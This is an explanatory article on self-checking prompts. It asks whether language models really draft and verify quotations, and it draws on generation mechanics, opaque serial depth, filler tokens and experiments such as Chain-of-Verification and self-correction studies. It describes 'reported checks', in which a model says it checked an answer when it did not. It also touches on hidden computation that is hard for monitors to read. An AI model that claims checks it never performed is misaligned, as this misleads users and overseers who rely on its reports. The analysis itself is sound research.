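# Self-checking prompts: do language models draft and verify answers when told to?

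## What self-checking prompts ask for, and where a check could take place

A self-checking prompt tells a language model to produce one or more candidate answers and verify them before it answers. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it sometimes generates statements with no basis in the document it has to work from, which developers call hallucinations. One kind is the fabricated quotation, which presents words as verbatim when the document does not contain them or the named person never said them. People often write self-checking prompts to prevent fabricated quotations, on the theory that a model will catch them if it compares its drafts with the document. Readers often cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model did any drafting or comparing.

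Take a short invented passage as the source:

> The harbour board met on Tuesday to discuss the north pier. Its engineer, Ruth Pell, had inspected the pier in March. "The pier can carry foot traffic this summer, but no vehicles until we replace the eastern piles," Pell told the board. Members voted five to two to pay for the repairs.

A user asks what Pell said about using the pier this summer. Here are three candidate quotations:

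- Exact: "The pier can carry foot traffic this summer, but no vehicles until we replace the eastern piles."
- Altered: "The pier can carry foot traffic this summer, but no lorries until we replace the eastern piles."
- Invented: "I would not let my own family walk on that pier."

The altered quotation differs from the passage by one word, and the word matters, since a ban on lorries would still let cars onto the pier. The invented quotation has no counterpart in the passage at all. Software can catch both by string matching, a method that appears in Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, an older help page from the company behind the Claude models. A self-checking prompt gives the job to the model instead. A composite example might run:

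> Answer the question with a quotation from the passage. Draft three possible quotations. Compare each draft with the passage, word for word. Return only a draft that matches exactly. If no draft matches, write "No matching quotation."

This wording specifies what the model should output but not where it should write the drafts. Read literally, "return only" keeps the drafts out of the answer, so a model that can write nowhere else must either break that instruction or skip the drafts.

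### Two published relatives

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a current guide for developers, includes a prompt much like the composite prompt. It asks Claude to draft a press release for a security product using only the supplied briefs and market reports. Claude must then look for a direct quote in the documents to support each claim, remove any claim that has none, and mark each removal with empty square brackets. This prompt asks for one draft instead of three and checks claims instead of quotations, but in both prompts the model drafts, then compares the result with the source, then discards what fails.

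Only part of that work has to appear in the output. According to Anthropic's explanation, Claude searches for quotes after generating a response, which suggests a written draft. But a finished press release with a few brackets in it would satisfy the prompt, even if it showed neither the first draft nor the supporting quotes. Even the brackets are weak evidence of that work, because a model can generate them without having drafted a claim to remove.

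Another prompt in the same guide, for analysing a privacy policy, is much more restrictive. Its numbered steps require Claude to extract exact quotes first and then analyse the policy, citing those quotes by number. The quotes therefore have to be written out, and a reader can compare them with the policy. Anthropic recommends this kind of extraction for documents of more than 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

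OpenAI's version is shorter and less specific about where the check happens. *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025), which OpenAI published in December 2025 for its then-newest model, includes a block of instructions labelled "high_risk_self_check" for legal, financial, compliance and safety-sensitive answers. Before finalizing, the model should "briefly re-scan your own answer" for unstated assumptions, for numbers or claims not grounded in the context, and for overly strong language. If it finds any, it should soften or qualify them and state its assumptions. An unsupported claim can therefore stay in the answer in a weaker form, whereas under Anthropic's press-release prompt the model would delete it.

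The block doesn't specify whether the answer to be re-scanned already exists as text. Elsewhere in the guide, Singh and Okcular suggest a "short internal outline" for long documents and a quick re-scan of the source before the model returns extracted data, but they don't specify where either would happen. In a shopping example from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), by contrast, part of the check must be written out. The model must verify that a replacement product meets the user's constraints, then quote the item's identifier and price back before it places the order. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their advice for newer models, but the question of where a check happens applies to any prompt of this type.

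### How a model produces an answer

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes text generation as a loop. Software joins the instructions, the passage and the question into one string and cuts it into tokens. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude, which would make Pell's sentence roughly 27 tokens long. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the layers of a neural network turn those lists into further numbers, called activations. The network then produces a probability for every token that might come next. One run of the network is called a forward pass.

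The software then picks a token. In the textbook's example, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. In sampling, the software picks at random in proportion to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response.

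The context is the text that the network can use at each step, and the context window is the limit on its length. For the harbour question, the context holds the prompt, the passage and everything the model has generated so far. That includes any draft, so later forward passes can use both the draft and the passage. But if "lorries" was only a less probable option and the model generated "vehicles" instead, "lorries" does not appear in the context.

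A model also cannot delete a word from a draft it has already generated. It has to write a new version after the old one, and other software may then hide the old one from the user. So if a model follows an instruction to "remove" a claim, either the claim was in an earlier text and the model wrote a corrected version after it, or the claim was never in any text.

A model can alter a quotation even when it is very likely to get each token right. Suppose that at each of the 27 tokens in Pell's sentence, the model has a 0.99 probability of generating the right one, given that all the earlier ones were right. The chance of an exact quotation is then 0.99^27, or about 76%. At 0.999 per token, it rises to about 97%. These probabilities are made up, and copying from a short passage may well be more reliable than either, but they illustrate why people want a second look at a long quotation.

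Many current models also generate reasoning text before the answer, in the same token-by-token loop. Users usually see only a summary of it, if anything. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, this text can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and it takes up space in the context window like any other text. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, in which a different model writes the summary and many recent models return no summary unless the developer requests one.

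Models do not always produce reasoning text. Singh and Okcular give the default reasoning level of GPT-5.2 as "none", and OpenAI explains that this setting, introduced with GPT-5.1, prevents the model from using reasoning tokens. A developer who pasted the self-check block into a GPT-5.2 application and kept the default settings would therefore be asking the model to re-scan a draft that it could write only in the answer itself. The later GPT-5.5 reasons at a medium level by default. Developers cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic notes that these models may skip it for a simple request. A question about one quotation in a four-sentence passage could easily count as simple.

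### Four ways the composite prompt could run

**Drafts in the answer.** The model ignores the literal sense of "return only" and generates something like this:

> Draft 1: "The pier can carry foot traffic this summer, but no lorries until we replace the eastern piles." This draft fails because the passage has "vehicles" instead of "lorries."
>
> Draft 2: "I would not let my own family walk on that pier." This draft fails because the passage has no such sentence.
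>
> Draft 3: "The pier can carry foot traffic this summer, but no vehicles until we replace the eastern piles." This draft matches the passage.
>
> Answer: "The pier can carry foot traffic this summer, but no vehicles until we replace the eastern piles."

This is a written check. The draft and the passage are both in the model's context when it generates the verdict on the "lorries" draft, and the verdicts are there too when it writes the answer. A reader can follow every step and find mistakes in it, but the user gets a longer answer than they asked for.

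**Drafts in reasoning text.** The model generates the same lines before the answer begins, and the user sees only the last quotation. This is still a written check, because the model has the same text to work with, and the answer follows the "return only" instruction exactly. However, the user loses most of the evidence, since a summary of the reasoning may mention that the model considered several quotations without including them.

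OpenAI does report to developers how many reasoning tokens each response used. Its sample record shows 1,024 reasoning tokens out of 1,186 output tokens. If the count is zero and the answer is a single quotation, the model wrote no drafts. A high count is less conclusive, because the model may have spent those tokens restating the question, or it may have found Pell's sentence at once and copied it three times. Those copies would satisfy the prompt's wording but leave the model no alternatives to choose between.

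**The model writes no drafts.** When reasoning text is switched off and the model takes "return only" literally, it can only write the answer itself, starting with an opening quotation mark, then "The", then "pier", and so on to the end of Pell's sentence. Any check would have to be a silent check, one that happens in the activations without any written text.

Anthropic rules out checking without written reasoning when it explains why reasoning text is useful, saying that a model that answers in a single pass has "no scratch work, no checking". But this is a product explanation and includes no measurements. A large network's activations hold a great deal that never reaches the text, and whether they ever hold something like three candidate quotations and a comparison is an empirical question. Next-token probabilities do not settle it, because even if they rank "vehicles" above "lorries" at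 one position, they are comparing options for one word rather than three complete drafts.

An instruction to check can improve an answer even if the model doesn't check anything, because the instruction is part of the context and so affects every probability the network computes. The phrase "word for word" in the composite prompt might raise the probability of "vehicles" from 0.95 to 0.99 by making exact copying more likely. OpenAI states that encouraging GPT-5.1 to "verify" its outputs improved how well it followed instructions about tools on longer tasks. That improvement could come from real verification or just from changed probabilities. For GPT-5.4, which again uses no reasoning tokens by default, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommends prompting the model to outline its steps before answering, which moves some of the work back into visible text.

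A **reported check** is a model's claim to have checked its answer. For example, the model returns a quotation and adds, "I drafted three quotations and compared each with the passage." The model generates this sentence in the same loop as the rest of its output. The claim may be true if it follows a written check, but it can also follow an answer produced with no drafts, because such sentences are a likely continuation of a prompt that demands checking. The composite prompt leaves no room for the claim, but a user can get it by asking "Did you check that?" in the next message. By then the reasoning text may be gone. In OpenAI's illustration of a multi-step conversation, the software carries the earlier questions and answers forward but discards the reasoning tokens, so the model can't consult any drafts it wrote there.

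Developers have to plan for this possibility. A sample prompt from OpenAI tells the model not to commit to optional checks, such as running tests, unless it will do them in the same session. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI advises developers to separate the instruction to take an action from the instruction to report it.

### Three conditions for a real check

A model performs a real check, in the sense that matters for the evidence in later sections, when it meets these conditions:

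1. A candidate exists before the model has settled on its answer.
2. The comparison depends on the source.
3. The verdict can change the answer.

The candidate may be text or, if silent checks are possible, a pattern in the activations. Ordinary copying does not meet this condition, because the model never has even a provisional quotation to compare with the passage. A model that generates Pell's sentence token by token still uses the passage throughout, and if someone edited the passage to read "lorries", the answer would change too.

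A model can appear to check its drafts thoroughly without using the source. It might write out all three drafts and pass the last one because the last draft in such lists is usually the correct one, or reject the family remark because it sounds unlike an engineer. To test for this, an experimenter can keep the drafts fixed and change "vehicles" to "lorries" in the passage. The verdicts on the exact and the altered quotation should then swap. If they stay the same, something other than the passage produced them.

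The verdict can also fail to affect the answer. A model might write "Rejected" next to the "lorries" draft and return that draft anyway, or give its answer first and the verdicts afterwards, when they come too late to change it. The obvious test is to replace "Matches" with "Rejected" in the text and let the model continue. If it still returns the same quotation, the original verdict may have had no effect. But the model may instead have compared the draft with the passage again and overridden the false verdict, so this test needs more care than the one with the edited passage. The condition requires only that the verdict *can* change the answer, so a first draft that passes and is returned unchanged has still had a real check if a failure would have stopped it.

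A model can check its answer and still reach the wrong verdict. It could compare the altered quotation with the passage, find that sixteen of its seventeen words agree, and accept it. A model can also copy Pell's sentence correctly at the first attempt without checking it, so a high score for accurate quotations is not by itself evidence that the model drafted or compared anything.

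## What theory predicts about drafting and checking

A common argument holds that a language model can't draft silently, because it only generates text and a draft is text. Anthropic's *Let Claude think*, an older guide for developers, contains a version of this argument. It warns that "thinking cannot happen without output" and that Claude can't think privately and return only the final answer. The second claim is out of date, because a model can now write pages of drafts in hidden reasoning text that the user never sees. But reasoning text is also output, so the first claim could still be true. If it is, a model can't check an answer without writing out the check.

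### What one step can pass to the next

The argument is right that a silent check has to finish before the first wrong word, because a model cannot delete a word it has already generated. The exact and the altered quotation share their first ten words, so a check could tell them apart as late as the eleventh. The invented remark about Pell's family is wrong from its first word, so the model would have to reject it before generating any of it.

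The argument wrongly assumes that each step passes only text to the next. Nearly all current language models are a type of network called a transformer. In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist compares a transformer to a program with numbered blocks of memory, one per layer. At each token, each layer writes some numbers into its own block, then reads what it wrote there at every earlier token. Software keeps these numbers while the model generates text, so when the model reaches the eleventh word of Pell's sentence, it can use calculations from all the earlier positions as well as the words themselves.

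*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a direct demonstration in which experimenters added a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text of the first turn was fixed, yet the probability of "yes" rose from about 0.8% to 39.9%. Stored activations can evidently carry information that the text lacks. But the experimenters put that information there, so the result isn't evidence that models store drafts this way on their own.

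This memory is also much less convenient than a page of notes. If a result first appears in layer 60, the early layers cannot use it at the next token, and the later layers that can use it have little of the network left to work on it. Information can get from the top of the network back to the bottom only through a generated token. In ordinary use, the software could also recompute all the stored numbers from the text, because chance enters only when it picks a token. Random sampling can make three written drafts differ, but three silent drafts would have to come from three different calculations running side by side.

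*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested whether models use the stored numbers to prepare for later words. In "pre-caching", a model does work at one token purely because it will help later. With "breadcrumbs", later tokens reuse whatever helped with the current one. To tell these apart, the researchers trained some models without letting errors at later tokens shape the calculations at earlier ones. On an artificial arithmetic task that rewarded preparation, a model trained this way had an error of 1.26, the same as answering zero every time, while a normally trained model had an error of 0.0074. In ordinary language, the restriction did little harm to small models such as GPT-2, so they probably did little pre-caching. The harm grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

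Preparation of this kind may cover only a few words. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that on one artificial task, the calculations before the output mostly concerned the next few tokens, while on a path-finding task they also contained information about later steps. Preparing a complete 27-token quotation before producing its first token would take a much longer plan than the first result suggests.

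### How many steps fit into a forward pass

A silent check also has to fit into the available layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the longest chain of simple operations, each on one or two numbers, that a network can perform without passing through readable text. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the chain is at most 4,490 operations long in the smallest version and 11,662 in the largest. Each operation is so small that even a toy network with two hidden layers of four units uses nine by the same method. The network can do far more work in parallel, because it processes every token of a prompt at once.

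Depth matters most when one step needs the result of another. To answer the question about the pier, a model might have to connect "its engineer" with Ruth Pell, Pell with the quotation, and the quotation with "this summer". *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes each attention layer as one round of communication between positions, so that a chain of *k* connections usually needs at least *k* layers. Some tasks need fewer. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) cites a construction that follows *k* chained lookups with about log₂ *k* + 2 layers, or six layers for sixteen lookups. Trained models can do much less than their layers allow. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), another survey, reports that LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the connecting fact in a two-step question but often failed to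 use it in the second step.

A model can probably manage the comparison that a self-checking prompt asks for, because a network can compare seventeen words with seventeen others all at once and then combine the results, which takes few sequential steps. Drafting is harder, because each token of a draft normally takes its own forward pass. A draft that the model doesn't write out would therefore need a shortcut. For an exact quotation, the model only has to represent which sentence of the passage it is going to copy, and it could conceivably weigh three sentences against each other in this way. An invented quotation has no location in the passage, so the activations would have to hold its wording, or at least enough of it for a comparison with the passage to show a mismatch.

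Looped transformers, a newer design, loosen the limit on steps by running some layers several times before generating a token. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI used this method in part of Astra and said it had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sebastian Raschka points out that such a model may need fewer written reasoning tokens because more of the computation happens in activations, but that a larger ordinary model would have the same effect. The change so far seems modest. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". It also finds that depth in open models has grown slowly and mostly follows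 the number of layers.

### What filler tokens can compute

A model could also get more room to work from filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer. They have no bearing on the problem, but each one adds a position with its own activations. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) analyses what these tokens make possible. Earlier theory limits transformers that answer immediately to a class of problems called TC⁰. These can be solved by circuits that have majority-vote gates, a fixed number of layers however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. If the number of filler tokens is also polynomial in that length, the circuit gets wider but no deeper, and its size stays polynomial. Filler tokens therefore cannot supply a long series of dependent steps, whereas written reasoning can, because each written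 token takes a result back to the first layer.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with enough filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) also finds that extra tokens let a model do more computation in parallel but don't add serial steps. Adding serial steps requires more layers or repeated ones. *Looped Transformers* (2026) also distinguishes a larger workspace from a longer sequence of operations.

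Pfau and colleagues also showed that the extra width can be useful. They trained a small four-layer model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, digit by digit, ignoring carried tens. With lists of twelve items, the model was right 100% of the time when it had dots before the answer and 66% of the time without them. The dots make possible a simple method in which each dot adds up one pair of items, the next layer checks for a third item that cancels the sum, and the final token checks whether any dot was matched with such an item. Silently comparing several candidates with a passage could have much the same structure.

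But the model did not learn this method easily. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on lists of fourteen items with dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, the same as with no dots. Training on written solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones didn't help it use the dots either. It needed written examples that split the problem into independent pieces, and it's not clear how often ordinary text contains them. In theory, a model could do some checks silently, but the theory gives little reason to expect that it has learned to. Experiments are needed to show whether deployed models benefit from filler tokens.

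In a second task, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but the last token of the input determined how to decode all the others. The model could therefore do little with the items as it read them, and filler tokens raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%. Pfau and colleagues compare this setup to a document followed by a question. If a user puts the passage about the pier first, the model likewise processes it without having seen the question, and any silent search has to happen in the tokens that follow.

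### Copying without checking

A model does not need a draft to quote accurately. Small components called attention heads assign weights to earlier positions in the text and draw information from those with high weights. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, some heads raise the probability of B. When the model has generated "this summer, but no", such a head can find the same words in the passage and raise the probability of "vehicles". At the next step, it can do the same for "until". In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings in this general way.

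*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) attributes copying from long documents to "retrieval heads", which *DySCO* (2026) puts at under 5% of all heads. In one example from *DeCoRe* (2024), a Llama 3 model with ten of these heads switched off hallucinated on a task in which the document contradicts the commonly known answer. An invented quotation could therefore come from weak copying, and stronger copying could prevent it without any verification.

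Ranking possible next words can give a different result from comparing whole drafts. Suppose a model could return one of six sentences. Five begin with "The" and have a probability of 0.12 each, while the sixth begins with "I" and has a probability of 0.4. The most probable first word is "The", at 0.6, although the most probable sentence begins with "I".

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that models also raise the probability of any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100. They call this contextual entrainment. Unlike pattern copying, it does not require the preceding words to match. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences, including false ones, in 26 models, though it was weaker in larger models.

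This is a possible drawback of written drafts. Once the "lorries" draft is in the context, it may be more likely to turn up in the answer than if the model hadn't written it, and the verdict "This draft fails" has to counteract that. Liu and Chu tested sentences supplied in the prompt rather than a model's own rejected drafts, so we can only guess at the size of the effect here.

### Two explanations for the same improvement

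If quotations improve after a developer adds a self-checking instruction, the model may have drafted, compared and rejected quotations as instructed. Or the instruction may only have changed the model's style or caution. For example, the phrase "word for word" might make copying heads more influential. The sentence "If no draft matches, write 'No matching quotation'" could make the model more likely to refuse in general, which would prevent some fabricated quotations because the model would quote less.

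The explanations differ in what they predict when an experimenter changes the prompt or the source:

| Change | The model checks drafts | Only copying improves | Only caution increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request to quote exactly or report no match replaces the drafting and checking steps | Fabrications increase | Little change | Little change |
| The passage has "lorries" instead of "vehicles" | The answer has "lorries" | The answer has "lorries" | The answer follows the passage no better than without the instruction |
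| The passage contains no words from Pell | The instruction adds refusals mainly here | The instruction adds few refusals | The instruction adds refusals here and on the original passage |

The plain request is the most useful of these controls, but it has to be as long and as emphatic as the instruction it replaces. Otherwise, the difference in results could come from emphasis. If both prompts work equally well, the model may have checked in neither case, or the plain request may have triggered the same silent check.

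Editing the passage can show that an answer depends on the source rather than on the model's memory of its training data, which matters more for famous speeches than for passages about harbour boards. But it can't distinguish checking from copying, because the answer would change with the edit in either case. Experimenters can distinguish the two by keeping a written draft fixed while they edit the passage. A silent draft has no text to keep fixed, so they have to look for evidence of it in indirect effects on behaviour or in the model's activations.

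### What a check can achieve

Simple arithmetic gives another way to tell the explanations apart. Suppose a draft has a 20% chance of containing a fabricated quotation, and the check flags 70% of drafts that contain one and 10% of drafts that don't. The model returns the first draft that the check doesn't flag, and gives no answer if the check flags every draft.

A single draft has a 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 probability of being bad and passing the check, and a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 probability of being good and passing. The model therefore answers 78% of the time and gives no answer the other 22%. About 7.7% of its answers (0.06 / 0.78) are bad. With three independent drafts, it gives no answer only if the check flags all three, which happens about 1.1% of the time (0.22³).

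| Drafts | Good answers per 100 questions | Bad answers per 100 questions | No answer | Bad share of delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 91.3 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 92.3 | 7.7 | almost 0 | 7.7% |

The extra drafts reduce abstention but don't change the share of delivered answers that are bad. The number of bad answers rises slightly, because the model now answers questions on which it would have abstained. Iyengar (2026) derives the general formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. If *a* is the probability that a draft is both good and accepted, and *s* is the probability that it is accepted at all, then *N* independent drafts produce a good answer with probability (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*). As *N* grows, this approaches *a*/*s* and never exceeds it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) likewise show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through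 Resampling* that when computer programs have to pass imperfect tests, more attempts can't lower the probability that a test accepts a wrong program.

For drafts of a given quality, a check lowers the share of bad answers only if it flags bad drafts at a higher rate than good ones. The odds that a draft is bad start at 1 to 4. Passing the check multiplies them by 0.3/0.9, the pass rate for bad drafts divided by the pass rate for good ones, which makes them 1 to 12. A check that caught 95% of bad drafts, still with 10% false alarms, would make them 1 to 72, so about 1.4% of delivered answers would be bad. A check that flagged 40% of both bad and good drafts would leave the bad share at 20%. With only one draft per question, its only effect would be to withhold 40% of answers.

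Pure caution is equivalent to that useless check. Better copying lowers the starting probability of error. If an instruction cut that probability from 20% to 7.7% by making the first attempt more accurate, the delivered answers would be as reliable as with the check in the example, even though the model had checked nothing. Varying the number of drafts could be a better test. If a model silently produces independent drafts, asking for three instead of one should cut abstentions from 22% to 1.1% in the example. On the rival explanation, the number in the prompt has no such role.

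### When drafts and checks share errors

It is generous to assume that three drafts by one model about one passage are independent. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose attempts at problems in the MATH benchmark succeed 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

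Quotations could easily behave the same way. Suppose that every draft is fabricated on one question in five, perhaps because the passage contains no suitable quotation, and every draft is good on the rest. The probability that a draft is bad is still 0.2 on average, and the check still catches each bad draft with probability 0.7, independently of the others. With one draft, 7.7% of delivered answers are bad, as before. With three, at least one draft passes the check on 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the bad questions, and the bad share of delivered answers rises to 14.1%. With many more drafts, it approaches 20%. The extra drafts mostly create more chances for a fabricated quotation to pass the check on questions where the model should have given no answer.

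The check can also repeat the error that produced the draft. If a model writes "lorries" because it represents the two words as near-synonyms, the same representation may lead it to accept "lorries" when it compares the draft with the passage. A second check may then add nothing. In the original example, rejecting any draft that either check flagged would reduce the bad share from 7.7% to 2.7% if the two checks made independent errors, but would leave it at 7.7% if the second always gave the same result as the first.

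Separate models can share errors too. Iyengar found that, on a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Adding judges to a majority vote can even make accepted answers less reliable, if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions. A model that judges its own draft, with the reasons for it still in context, seems at least as likely as a separate model to repeat an error.

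String matching, by contrast, doesn't share the model's errors, because it only compares characters. It treats "lorries" and "vehicles" as different words, even though a lorry is a vehicle. But it can reject a good quotation because of a curly apostrophe, and it will accept an exact sentence that is irrelevant to the question.

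## Experiments on checks that are written out

The best-known experiments on written checks date from 2022 and 2023, and their results seem to conflict. One method roughly halved the number of wrong facts in short biographies, but another made models less accurate on nearly every test. The two methods gave the model different tasks, and later experiments suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

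### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model question its own draft. One of their examples asks for politicians born in New York:

1. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
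3. It answers them. Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It writes a new list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

The researchers varied the third step. In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in its context. In the "two-step" version, a second prompt contains the questions but not the draft. The "factored" version gives each question its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers. "Factor and revise" adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares the answer with the draft and marks any inconsistency.

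They tested these versions on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Task and measure | No check | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor and revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace: share of listed names that are right | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% | not tested |
| Members of Wikipedia categories: share of listed names that are right | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% | not tested |
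| Questions with several short answers: F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing answers | 0.39 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.48 | not tested |
| Biographies: share of facts that an automatic fact-checker supports | 55.9% | 60.8% | not tested | 63.7% | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks, though the first two had only 56 and 55 questions. This fits with contextual entrainment, since a model with its draft in context is more likely to repeat what the draft contains. A single prompt, like the composite one about the harbour board, runs in one context, so its closest match is the joint version, which had the smallest gains. To get the larger gains, software has to split the work into separate prompts.

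The form of the question also mattered. On the Wikipedia categories, the factored version reached 22% with open questions but 19% with yes/no questions, which is the form of a check like "Does this draft match the passage?" In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained.

The method probably works because the questions are easier than the original task. Only about 17% of the names in the birthplace drafts were right, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the questions about individual names.

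Caution alone can't explain the improvement. The two-step version cut the average number of right names per list by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38, but it cut wrong names by more than three quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68. If the model had only become more reluctant to name people, it should have dropped both at similar rates. In the biographies, factor and revise cut the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. Based on the shares in the table, roughly 9 facts were right both before and after, while the number of wrong ones fell from about 7 to between 3 and 4.

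The answers improved, apparently because of the checks. But the model had no source to compare its drafts with, so every check relied on its memory. Even for the third task, which came from a reading-comprehension benchmark, Dhuliawala and colleagues left out the documents. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without a source, the method may confirm wrong answers, particularly in technical fields where details change often.

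### Voting instead of checking

Self-consistency also starts from several candidate answers, but the model never checks them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem, each with its own written reasoning, and used software to pick the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 56.5% with a single solution to 74.4%. The weaker UL2-20B model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

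A vote can find the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. If 12 of 40 solutions reach the correct answer, 18, and the other 28 are spread over ten different numbers, 18 will usually win. Voting fails when the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole solution, adjusted for length. The result was almost the same, at 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. The benefit therefore came from agreement between samples, and weighting by probability contributed little.

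For this method to work, software must be able to tell when two answers are the same. Exact copies of Pell's sentence would qualify, and they could outvote an occasional "lorries". But the procedure never compares an answer with a source, so the experiment supports only the claim that answers improve. Voting also sets a standard for methods that do involve checking, since a self-checking method that uses nine responses should beat a vote among nine.

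### Asking the model to find its own mistakes

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with a simple vote among the same number of responses. On GSM8K, two rounds of debate, which used nine responses, scored 83.0%. A vote among nine responses scored 88.2%.

Their main experiment was closer to an ordinary self-checking prompt. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again in light of the review. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

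| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Some of these drops are small. The GPT-4 and Llama figures come from samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4's loss of 2.5 points on common sense amounts to five questions. GPT-3.5 fell much further, and on the full common-sense test. The test's wrong options often looked relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review pushed the model towards choosing a different option.

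One of the review prompts told the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy with a more neutral prompt, which told them that the answer could be either correct or incorrect.

In the experiment, the model had to decide without outside help whether its answer was wrong and whether to replace it. Earlier studies had reported large gains from similar prompts, but their software checked each answer against the known correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The model couldn't tell when its first answer needed replacing, though it could often produce a better second one.

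This result need not contradict Chain-of-Verification. A verification question such as "Where was Bloomberg born?" is new and simpler than the original question, and in the better versions the model answers it without seeing the draft. A model reviewing a maths solution faces the same problem again, with a possibly wrong solution in view. Comparing a quotation with a passage differs from both because the context already contains the evidence needed for the verdict. Huang and colleagues tested reasoning and recall, so their result doesn't show that models are bad at comparing texts. It also doesn't show better answers or any dependence on a source.

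### Would a plain request do as well?

The same paper contains something close to the plain-request control described earlier. In another group's study, self-correction had appeared very effective on a writing task that required a model to use 20 to 30 given concepts in coherent sentences. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5, coverage of the concepts rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after several rounds of feedback. But the original prompt had never clearly stated that the model must use *all* the concepts; only the feedback did.

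The researchers added one sentence to the first prompt, telling the model to write a paragraph that included all of the concepts. Coverage reached 81.8% at the first attempt, and adding self-correction afterwards lowered it to 75.1%. The apparent benefit of checking had come from stating the task more clearly. A developer who adds "Compare each draft with the passage, word for word" to a prompt that never asked for exact quotation could easily credit the check for an improvement that came from stating the requirement.

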